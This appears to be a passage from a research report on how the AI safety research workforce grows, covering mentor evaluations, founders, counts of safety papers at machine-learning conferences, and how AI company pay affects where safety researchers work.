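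The MATS residency has a similar aim. One of its three tracks is for established academics and industry researchers whose work is close to safety, but the tracks share 30 places a year. Residencies like these could also help with the problem of trust. Three organisations in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and one professional with about fifteen years' senior experience in digital products found that organisations saw no use for it. A professor who has spent six months at Anthropic has colleagues whose recommendation other safety organisations will believe.

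Managers need less of this preparation. A member of the 2024 study's team noted that Google DeepMind and several growing organisations had relaxed their requirements for managers, in DeepMind's case by separating people management from research leadership. A manager recruited from an ordinary technology company can then handle hiring, planning and performance reviews, leaving the senior researcher more time to discuss research with juniors. This raises k without another person with research taste. Relaxing the requirements won't help an organisation that has good managers but nobody who can choose its next project.

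### Mentor evaluations and work trials

Several of MATS Research's interviewees wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers would then depend less on whom they know. MATS mentors already score fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores mostly rise and fall together. In each of four cohorts, a single factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the scores had been unrelated. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's research also tends to rate everything else highly.

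So a more elaborate form would probably give employers little more than an overall grade. But an overall grade from a mentor who supervised someone for three months may be more useful to them than a professor's letter, as long as they know how generously that mentor usually grades.

MATS's data also offer a partial test of whether employers are right to trust references from people in the field. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* tested whether the kind of referee helped to predict which applicants mentors would want. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, a model using only references would pick the ranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. References from AI safety organisations were the most favourable sign. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows in one cohort and found that those with a referee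 at a safety organisation later received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, only slightly above the 7.31 for the rest. Among the 59 with full data, knowing about the reference added nothing to the reviewers' assessment of the application.

These results suggest that merely being known to someone in the field is a weak sign of ability, so an employer who considers only such people will miss others who are just as good. The results are not a fair test of what employers do, though, because MATS recorded only where the referee worked, while a manager who calls a trusted colleague learns what that colleague thinks of the candidate.

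Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as a fellowship does, though less research would get done. A good reason to watch people work is that, across three cohorts, MATS found that scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated them.

The proposed four-week trial can show whether somebody works well in a team with the supervision available there. Other employers consider three months too short because even that may not show whether somebody could work without supervision. Trials also take up mentors' time. An employer who tries out four people for four weeks each to hire one spends sixteen weeks on supervision, twelve of them on people who then leave. Few people with a job can take four weeks off, and some of the experienced professionals in the 2026 interviews found even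 work tests of a few days difficult because of travel, visas and other commitments.

Evaluations and trials don't directly create mentors, so they can speed up growth only if better information leads employers to take on juniors they now reject, and if those juniors go on to mentor others.

### More founders

Kidd argues that the field needs more founders because new organisations create jobs, supervision and training that existing ones don't provide. Kidd thinks the field discourages founders by giving researchers more status and often better pay, so people who could start an organisation become researchers instead or leave the field. Kidd also says that grantmakers have slowed the growth of new organisations, sometimes deliberately. An influential 2022 memo argued against mass recruitment because it would dilute the quality of the field, while frontier AI companies kept growing two- or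 threefold a year. Finally, Kidd thinks the cautious, sceptical people who worry most about AI are less likely to enjoy the risks of founding an organisation.

Kidd replies to the objection about quality that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that the field would probably achieve more even if the average researcher became somewhat worse. Kidd acknowledges that heading MATS is a conflict of interest and that the evidence for these views is less than ideal.

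A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that more people should start organisations, but found the post's arguments weak and rejected the idea that the field can't grow without more founders. The commenter also asked whether the most obvious AI safety founders aren't those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. All three build frontier models, so encouraging founders could also add to capabilities research.

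Whether a new organisation adds to the supply of mentors depends on who founds it. A senior researcher who starts one has to spend time on fundraising, payroll and recruitment, and so supervises less. But if a headcount limit at a large company had kept that researcher from supervising anyone, founding might let them start. The best case is probably an Amplifier founding an organisation with a researcher, because the researcher can keep mentoring. Founding can also turn a former trainee into a mentor. MATS points to Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a former fellow who now mentors new ones.

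Programmes for founders have begun to appear. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme was its first with a track for founding organisations and fieldbuilding. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, offers a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding through its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* programme (2026). The salary in Washington is typically $80,000 to $180,000, so one attempt there costs up to about $330,000, excluding GovAI's staff time. GovAI expects some participants to decide against launching anything. If one in three succeeded, each new organisation would cost up to about $1 million, much less than the $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Tsimerman's institute.

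One professional in the 2026 interviews worried that a field full of founders would produce many disconnected projects when promising existing projects need help to grow. A new three-person organisation needs its own director, fundraiser and accounts, whereas a good manager could let an existing team hire another five researchers. The same interviewee saw a case for trying many things at once, since nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work. That case is stronger for research that no existing organisation wants to supervise than for another team doing the same evaluations as other organisations.

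## Have machine-learning researchers moved into safety since 2022?

Machine learning researchers publish far more on safety than they did in 2022. At three leading conferences, safety papers rose from 48 that year to 744 in 2025, while the total number of papers rose about two and a half times. Most of the recent safety papers have no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, so a large part of the growth seems to have come without the field's own fellowships and grants. It is much less clear how many of the authors have become safety researchers. Most have probably published only one safety paper, and nobody seems to have traced their earlier work.

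### Counting safety papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested whether safety research deals with racism and found that it almost never does. To identify safety papers, they had a language model classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
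| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The model classified papers by their titles and abstracts in two stages. The first was a quick screen that sorted every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro instructed the model to put unclear cases in safety or ethics, because they had no way to recover a paper dropped at this stage. The screen put 3,172 papers in the safety class. In the second stage, the model used a longer prompt with worked examples of borderline cases to classify safety as a paper's main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182.

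A second model, from a different developer, repeated both stages on samples of 400 to 450 papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers should pass the screen and 85% of the time on which ones treated safety or ethics as more than a side note. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second.

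One author then judged papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model in 12 of 30 cases from the screen and 29 of 34 from the second stage. In all 18 of its mistakes at the screen, the original model kept a paper it should have dropped, and the second stage is meant to remove such papers. The counts are probably sound for the definition Silva and Oduro chose, although these checks would miss any paper that both models got wrong.

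From 2020 to 2025, the field elasticity (growth in safety research relative to machine learning) comes to:

- ln(1,282 ÷ 34) ÷ ln(20,160 ÷ 6,946) = 3.63 ÷ 1.07 = 3.4

An elasticity of 3.4 can't last, because if the total number of papers tripled again with the same elasticity, safety's share would rise from 6.4% to about 90%. The elasticity has already fallen, from 4.3 between 2023 and 2024 to 2.4 between 2024 and 2025.

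### How the definition changes the elasticity

| Count | Years | Safety papers | All papers | Field elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, final count | 2020–25 | 34 → 1,282 | 6,946 → 20,160 | 3.4 |
| Silva and Oduro, first screen only | 2020–25 | about 150 → 1,600 | 6,946 → 20,160 | 2.2 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2022–25 | 48 → 744 | 4,998 → 12,249 | 3.1 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2022–25 | about 600 → 2,000 | about 6,700 → 16,700 | 1.3 |

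*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post with an accompanying website, covers only the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but its data continue into 2026, when safety's share of papers reached 8.3%. Its elasticity estimate is close to Silva and Oduro's, but the two estimates could share the same errors, because both studies used versions of the same DeepSeek model to sort papers into almost the same four classes.

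Work moving over from language conferences can't be the main explanation for the growth at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, because Silva and Oduro counted both kinds of conference and still found rapid growth. It could still explain some of the growth. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that established language researchers have been moving to other conferences, and that those who moved had changed topic more than those who stayed.

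For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords on a much wider range of harms, including hate speech, sexual content and factual errors. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. These figures are rounded, and other totals in the paper would put the elasticity nearer 1.1.

A broad definition gives a lower elasticity mainly because it starts from a larger base. It includes work on hate speech and on robustness (whether a model still behaves well on unusual or hostile inputs), which researchers had already been doing for years. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review in which robustness and safe reinforcement learning feature heavily, finds that publications have increased since 2016. Under the narrow definition, there were almost no papers in 2020, so a few hundred more were a very large percentage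 increase.

Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which applied a broader definition of safety to many of the same papers. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in their own safety class and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

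Even within Silva and Oduro's data, a looser screen gives a lower elasticity. They argue that the first screen shows the same trend as the final count, because its share of papers is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. But adding a similar amount to every year's share reduces its proportional growth. The screened share would have risen from roughly 2.2% to 8.1%, which lowers the elasticity from 3.4 to about 2.2.

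The narrower counts are a better guide to research on serious harm from capable systems, and an elasticity of 2 to 3.5 is more relevant there than 1.3. All four estimates exceed 1, so safety's share grew under every definition.

Safety research gained much less relative to research on generative AI, the systems that write text or make images. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that papers on generative AI rose from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025, when they made up half of the total. Against that tenfold rise, the increase from 48 to 744 safety papers gives an elasticity of only about 1.2, and Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader safety count gives about 0.5. The first figure is rough because the two counts cover different conferences. Still, it suggests that safety research grew faster than machine learning overall largely because machine-learning researchers turned to language models, which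 most safety researchers now also study.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* can also help test whether researchers move into safety as AI grows, without targeted support. It searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It found a link in only 150 of 954 papers from 2026 (16%), compared with about a third of papers from all earlier years combined.

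Safety papers without a link made up about 7% of all papers accepted at the two 2026 conferences, which is more than the share of all safety papers in 2025. The search certainly missed some links, including about 10% of affiliations by the post's estimate. But even if it had missed half of the linked papers, those without a link would have been 5.5% of the total in 2026, compared with 4.2% for all safety papers in 2024. Their share is rising, so their field elasticity is above 1.

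This is the best evidence that some safety research grows without anyone in the field arranging it, though the authors may have had help that their acknowledgements don't mention. A doctoral student, for example, may have taken a free introductory course in AI safety or built on tools that Anthropic published.

Many of these authors probably work at universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. These made up 14% of the universities' generative AI papers and 20% of the companies'. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) found that universities remained the largest source of AI preprints during the surge that followed ChatGPT's release.

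### New researchers or old ones?

The new authors could be people starting out in research or established researchers who changed topic. None of the available studies traces the earlier work of people who write safety papers, so they offer only partial evidence on which is the case.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, by 20,690 authors, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 4,564 of these authors (22%) had written two or more of the papers. Among them, 1,233 had written only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328 on a mixture. So at most about 3,600 people had published repeatedly and done at least some work on safety, even under a broad definition. The true number of lasting entrants may be higher, because many authors published their first safety paper too recently to have written a second, and the data leave out the 2025 editions of NeurIPS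 and ICML.

In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual researchers across all of computer science, not just safety. The number of people who posted a computer science preprint nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, and two-thirds of those active in 2025 had posted their first after 2021. But when Li and colleagues matched names to other databases, they found that about three-quarters of the people who posted a first preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. If safety papers draw on the same mix, about one in six of their authors posted a first preprint after 2021 and had no earlier publications. The true share could be larger, since newcomers with no earlier publications were among the fastest-growing groups.

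Two other studies suggest that people often move in mid-career. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) used records of 3.7 million authors to model which computer scientists move into AI. It found that those with intermediate levels of experience and standing were the most likely to move. *What holds AI safety together?* examined 200 well-known safety papers and found that fewer than 10% of their authors had changed or combined institutions, and that most of those who had were mid-career researchers, not new graduates. Its sample is small and hand-picked, as several commenters complained, and researchers can change employer without changing topic.

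Researchers seem to rarely make large changes of topic. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compared the mix of topics in each author's papers from one period to the next and found that most authors in five AI subfields kept to similar topics. Researchers are therefore most likely to enter safety through a topic close to their existing work. For example, someone who already trains or tests language models could write a paper on making them refuse harmful requests, and may or may not write another.

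Whether such people stay could depend on whom they work with. Li and colleagues found that new computer science authors were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years if their first paper had an experienced co-author. The co-author may not be the cause, because experienced researchers may choose the most committed students. But if experienced co-authors do help people stay in safety, newcomers from machine learning need mentors as much as fellows do.

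Researchers could settle the question with little new work by applying Li and colleagues' method for finding an author's earlier publications to Silva and Oduro's list of 2,182 safety papers. This would show how many authors came from robustness, language processing or more distant fields.

### Old work under a new name

Renaming is easiest to see in interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on the inner circuits of image models, and it later spread to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how its spread brought a new community into an area where language researchers had published similar work since at least 2016. The newcomers often came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed AI might threaten human existence. Established researchers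 complained that the newcomers kept reinventing known methods, but many then adopted the new label because it attracted students and grants.

So interpretability gained both new researchers and people whose existing work was relabeled as interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does this relabeling explicitly by including research from as early as 1986 in the history of mechanistic interpretability.

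A model that classifies papers by what they describe rather than by their labels should make fewer errors when a term becomes fashionable. Silva and Oduro's rules count any interpretability work that gives general insight into how models reason, whatever its authors call it. Yet they found only about 19 such papers in 2020 across all ten conferences. The main association for language processing had just given interpretability its own conference track, so the model probably put a good deal more work of this kind in other classes. If today's authors describe the same kind of experiment in terms of safety, some of the growth since then reflects a change in wording.

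Comparing the counts gives a rough idea of how much people may have shifted within the wider field. If every paper in the narrow count also belonged to Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad one, the rest of the broad count would have fallen from about 8% of the total in 2022 to under 6% in 2025, which would suggest that newer safety topics had partly replaced older ones. The actual overlap is less complete, because an interpretability paper may not mention any of the harms on Chalkidis and Søgaard's list.

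Researchers also have a reason to present capabilities research as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that this can appeal to grantmakers, and that people tend to label anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. Silva and Oduro guard against this by putting general reliability improvements in a separate class, but a model that reads only abstracts can't check whether a paper's stated purpose is sincere.

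### Which skills have grown

Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. Interpretability accounts for 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong) for 422, and alignment training (adjusting a model so that it behaves as intended) for 398. All three suit someone with ordinary machine learning skills, a model and some computing time. An automatic score usually shows whether the experiment worked, and 94% of the safety papers rely on such scores. Only about 1% study people, and 0.4% audit a system.

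Other areas of safety research have hardly grown. Scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) were the subject of 28 papers in total over six years. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so its elasticity is close to zero. Growth in machine learning therefore seems to bring people mainly into the kinds of safety research closest to their existing work, as Myers's finding on the cost of changing topic would suggest.

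The mix of topics has also changed with the technology. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 this had fallen to 33%, and 60% were about attacking, constraining or testing models. This work needs people who can run experiments quickly, the Iterators whom many employers want. The papers provide little evidence of growth in the number of people who can come up with a new research agenda.

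### Why researchers moved

Safety's share of papers rose slowly until 2023, then jumped from 1.5% to 4.0% in 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a paper usually takes several months to write and several more to get through review, so we would expect its effects to appear at about that time. The growth of red-teaming and alignment training, which are mostly about chat models, is also consistent with an effect of ChatGPT. But several other things happened at about the same time, and none of these studies surveyed a representative sample of authors about why they had changed topic.

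Public warnings may have drawn some researchers into safety. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, began warning that it could become a danger to humanity. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that year that machines overtaking people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These warnings plausibly made safety more respectable among their colleagues, but there is little sign of this in the papers. If fear of losing control of AI had been the main motive, there should be more than a handful of papers on control and scheming. Silva and Oduro found no mention of any harm in 37% of the safety abstracts. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that arguments about existential risk drew people into mechanistic interpretability, but this began before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings.

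Open models probably mattered more. About 38% of the safety papers analyse a model's internal workings, which outsiders can't do with a model they can reach only through a chat window. Once companies such as Meta released capable models for anyone to download, university groups could run these experiments themselves. The nonprofit EleutherAI, for example, trained interpretability tools on every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model small enough for a modest laboratory. Nobody has measured how many people open models brought into safety, so their importance is inferred from the kind of work safety researchers do.

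The case that funding caused the shift is weaker. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers at the three conferences, far more than any other philanthropic funder, but that is only about 5% of the safety papers. Its largest funding increases came in 2025 and later, too late to explain the jump in 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which assembles 323 events in the field's history, finds that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. Grants could still have contributed indirectly by paying for the early work that others then copied.

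Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some thought that publishing would speed up dangerous capabilities. They later began to submit to conferences, and in 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on the subject. Part of the growth in papers therefore came from people already doing safety research who only changed where they published it. The conferences don't seem to have lowered their standards in general, since acceptance rates at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS stayed between 20% and 30%.

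Chalkidis and Søgaard give a less flattering account of how researchers choose topics, which they admit rests largely on their own perceptions. They suggest that companies work on harms that regulators punish or that put customers off, and that academics follow the companies because industry now leads the field. Academics also need to publish often, so they prefer problems that are easy to measure. Their account would explain why red-teaming, where a successful attack is easy to demonstrate, has grown so much faster than theory.

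### Why papers are a poor measure of people

The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of technical staff at safety organisations at only about twice the earlier estimate. Much of the difference comes from university authors, whom the headcount leaves out. Few of them work on safety full-time, and a professor who supervises one safety paper alongside ten on other subjects adds as much to the paper count as someone who spends the whole year on one safety paper.

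A paper also doesn't prove that its authors are qualified researchers. Computer science preprints now have 4.75 authors on average, up from 2.64 in the early 2010s, and some of those authors may have run a single experiment under close supervision. Computer scientists who published in both 2021 and 2025 also produced 41% more in 2025, according to Li and colleagues, who divided the credit for each paper among its authors. But additional authors account for almost all of the growth in computer science papers since 2022, so rising productivity probably explains only a small part of the growth in safety papers.

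In other ways, conference papers understate the amount of safety research. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some evaluation work appears. Much of the research on control and dangerous capabilities comes from companies and nonprofits that can publish reports on their own websites within days, without a conference's approval. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed a close-knit community that exchanged ideas through forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and relied heavily on personal reputation. Someone can be influential in that community without publishing at NeurIPS.

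The output of MATS suggests how much safety research is missing from counts of conference papers. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* estimated that MATS had contributed to about 185 papers, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits it as the main organisation behind only 48 conference papers. Some of the others may be counted under a mentor's employer, and some may have appeared at workshops or only as preprints. Estimating the number of safety researchers from conference papers would therefore miss some people who work on safety full-time and include many who wrote about it once.

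## How does pay at AI companies affect who works on safety?

AI companies pay very well for the skills that safety and capabilities research share. Their pay seems to draw safety researchers from nonprofits and government into company safety teams more than it draws them out of safety work. These moves can still shrink the field, because companies can usually replace a safety researcher more easily than nonprofits can. Nobody seems to have tracked safety researchers systematically from job to job, so the evidence is limited to some published salaries, a few well-reported moves and some economic reasoning.

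### What different employers pay

The current competition for AI researchers began in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new research group. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The competition was still intensifying a year later. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that two prominent researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on protein structure, went to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at Character.AI. No comparable offer to a safety researcher seems to have been made public.

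Pay for less famous people is easier to compare. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives Anthropic's base salary for staff software engineers, a senior grade, as $320,000 to $405,000. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of the normal civil-service salary.

| Post | Yearly salary | Shares |
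|---|---|---|
| Staff software engineer, Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 | yes |
| METR, advertised maximum in August 2026 | $503,000 | no |
| Researcher with their own agenda, MATS residency | $155,000–285,000 | no |
| Researcher, UK AI Security Institute (2025) | about $85,000–190,000 | no |
| Postdoc at an American university | roughly $60,000–80,000 | no |

METR's best-paid staff can earn a higher salary than Anthropic's staff engineers. Anthropic doesn't obviously pay less for safety work either, since its residency for senior people moving into safety pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Shares make a much larger difference. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. At the closing price on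 20 November, $88.30, those shares were worth about $28 billion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has more than 5,000 staff, so this is roughly $5.6 million per employee. The average employee could sell less than that, because some of the shares belong to people who have left, and early recruits presumably own far more than recent ones. The estimate also excludes shares that people could not sell immediately.

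A nonprofit could in principle offer more cash to make up for having no shares. About 465 of the 600 technical FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list work outside the three best-known companies and the UK institute. Paying each of them another $500,000 a year would cost about $230 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Nearly all of that would go to people already doing the work, so the raises would be worth paying only if many of them were about to leave or the higher pay attracted many others.

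The UK institute can't easily do the same within civil-service pay rules. Its top salary is about half what Anthropic pays a staff engineer, excluding shares. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have London offices, so researchers in the city can take a company's offer without moving. The institute's recruits must also pass security vetting, which rules out some foreign candidates. Yet McAleese counts more technical safety staff at the institute than at any other organisation, so modest pay hasn't kept it small. Government work also attracts researchers in other ways, such as through access to companies' models and influence on ministers. The pay ceiling probably makes it harder to keep senior researchers, who have the best alternatives. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was the institute's chief scientist before leading Resolution.

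### Who stays when outside pay rises

Someone who could do either kind of work will choose safety if:

- pay in safety + value placed on the work > best pay elsewhere

The value a researcher places on safety work is the most yearly pay they would give up to do it. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work at both AI companies and safety organisations, and safety organisations pay $250,000 a year. Of these researchers, 500 wouldn't give up any pay to work on safety, 250 would give up $100,000 a year, 150 would give up $300,000, 80 would give up $1 million, and 20 would give up $5 million.

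| Best pay elsewhere | Pay given up by choosing safety | People who choose safety |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $50,000 | 500 |
| $450,000 | $200,000 | 250 |
| $750,000 | $500,000 | 100 |
| $2 million | $1.75 million | 20 |

As outside pay rises, the pool shrinks to the people who care most about the work, and raising safety pay can become less effective. When the best pay elsewhere is $450,000, raising safety pay from $250,000 to $400,000 doubles the pool to 500 people, a wage elasticity of about 1.5. When the best pay elsewhere is $750,000, the same raise attracts nobody, because everyone who would accept a $350,000 sacrifice had already accepted one of $500,000. Real preferences vary more smoothly than in this example, so a raise would usually attract at least a few people. Still, a wage elasticity measured before the pay offers of 2025 might be a poor guide to what a raise would do now.

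In the example, everyone has the same outside offer, but companies offer the most to the people they think are best. Suppose two researchers would each give up to $300,000 a year to work on safety. One could earn $450,000 elsewhere and stays at a nonprofit that pays $250,000. The other could earn $1 million, so the nonprofit would have to pay at least $700,000 to keep them. High outside pay can therefore lower the average ability of those who stay, unless more able researchers also care more about safety.

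### What scientists give up for work they value

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) tested whether scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. Comparing scientists who have this freedom with those who don't can give the wrong answer, because firms tend to offer it to their best people, who would earn more anyway. Myers sets out Stern's model in lecture slides. With the letters changed, and y for what a scientist would earn in an ordinary job, it comes to:

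- Pay in a job with scientific freedom = y × (1 + s × b − a)
- A firm offers such a job only if y × (1 − s) × (b − a) > c

Here a is how much the scientist values the freedom, and b is the extra revenue the firm earns from it, both per dollar of y. The scientist receives a share s of that revenue, and allowing the freedom costs the firm c.

If a = 0.3, b = 0.5, s = 0.4 and c = $18,000, a scientist who would earn $200,000 in an ordinary job gets an offer of $180,000 with freedom. One who would earn $120,000 gets no such offer, because the firm would gain only $14,400, which is less than c. The scientist with more freedom therefore earns $60,000 more than the other, despite giving up $20,000 for that freedom.

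Stern avoided this mistake by asking biologists about all their job offers and comparing the offers made to the same person. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, but this discount did not show up when Stern compared different people. The method relies on the assumptions that every firm judges a given scientist's ability the same way and that people with several offers are similar to people with one. Myers notes that Stern also tried to include only serious offers.

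In Stern's model, scientists value freedom in proportion to their ability. If people value safety work in the same way, larger outside offers needn't drive out the best safety researchers. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Stern's method would suit the question well. A survey could ask researchers who had offers from both a company and a nonprofit what each offer would have paid, counting shares separately, and which one they accepted.

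Companies can benefit from the same willingness to accept less pay. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on aligning highly capable AI, left for Anthropic over safety concerns. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of such concerns and suggested that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless. But an engineer who chooses Anthropic for its reputation may then work on capabilities, in which case their concern for safety helps Anthropic recruit without adding anyone to safety research.

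Anthropic tries to find out how much candidates care about things other than money. According to Fore, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has reportedly worried that large financial rewards make it harder to retain employees who are committed to its mission. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of commitment, especially when some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching for the hiring process.

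### Which moves change the total?

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes a move from a funder to an AI company. Carlsmith had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and eventually led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document setting out how they should behave. The move did not change the number of people working on AI safety, but it may have reduced the amount of public analysis, because Carlsmith's old team wanted a sceptical outsider to be able to follow the funder's reasoning about AI and say where it went wrong.

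Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, with plans to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that people outside can't see what the companies are building, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

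In contrast, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left the field altogether. He resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 to write and to study for a poetry degree, Global News reported.

When a researcher moves from one safety job to another, the effect on the number of people working on safety depends on who fills the vacancies. Suppose a company and a nonprofit each have ten safety posts. The company can fill any vacancy with one of its own engineers, but the nonprofit can't fill two of its posts, so 18 people work on safety. If a company researcher moves to the nonprofit, an engineer fills the company post and the total rises to 19. If a nonprofit researcher instead takes a company post that an engineer would have filled, the nonprofit drops to seven people and the total falls to 17.

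METR's unfilled posts, and MATS Research's finding that frontier companies fill many implementation jobs from their own engineering staff, suggest that this example is fairly realistic for work close to engineering. By the same reasoning, Benton's move may have added one person to the field, though the gain in research would be smaller at first because a transferred engineer can't immediately do the work of an experienced safety researcher. For a job as unusual as Carlsmith's, the company might not have found anyone else suitable, in which case hiring from a funder displaced no other candidate. A company might also create an extra safety post to hire a particular person, which would leave the number of people in the field unchanged.

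### Does safety training supply capabilities teams?

Anthropic's history is the strongest evidence that the AI safety community can help to start a frontier company whose systems it worries about. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and that the company had a safety team before it had a product. Many of those employees joined before today's large fellowships existed, so this is evidence about the community more than about its training programmes.

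Data on the programmes themselves are poor, because MATS's retention figures don't reliably separate safety from capabilities work at frontier companies. If one in ten of the roughly 280 people who now go through MATS each year took a capabilities job, those 28 people would be a tiny addition to the frontier companies, one of which has more than 5,000 employees. In technical safety, they would have enlarged a field of about 600 people by nearly 5%. For ordinary alumni, the loss to safety therefore probably matters more than the gain to capabilities.

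Some of the 28 would have joined a capabilities team even without a fellowship. Critics who doubt that fellowships bring many people into safety who wouldn't have entered anyway should apply the same doubt to capabilities. A fellowship does most harm if it gives someone who would have worked outside AI the skills and contacts to join a capabilities team. It could also do serious harm if a single alumnus founds a frontier company, and an average would obscure this.

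One argument for company jobs is that safety staff can do things there that outsiders can't. Carlsmith can help decide how Claude should behave before Anthropic trains it, and Shah's team can build safety measures into Gemini. A nonprofit has to persuade a company to use its ideas. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, said the company had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to keep up with competitors. But Coxon expected the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

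Inside access doesn't guarantee influence, though. Benton knows many company safety researchers who feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop, and fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Staff also have little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board. Other employees receive a class of shares that carries votes only on certain limited matters, so they have to rely on persuasion or on being hard to replace. A shortage of senior safety researchers strengthens their position, but a large supply of fellowship graduates could weaken it.

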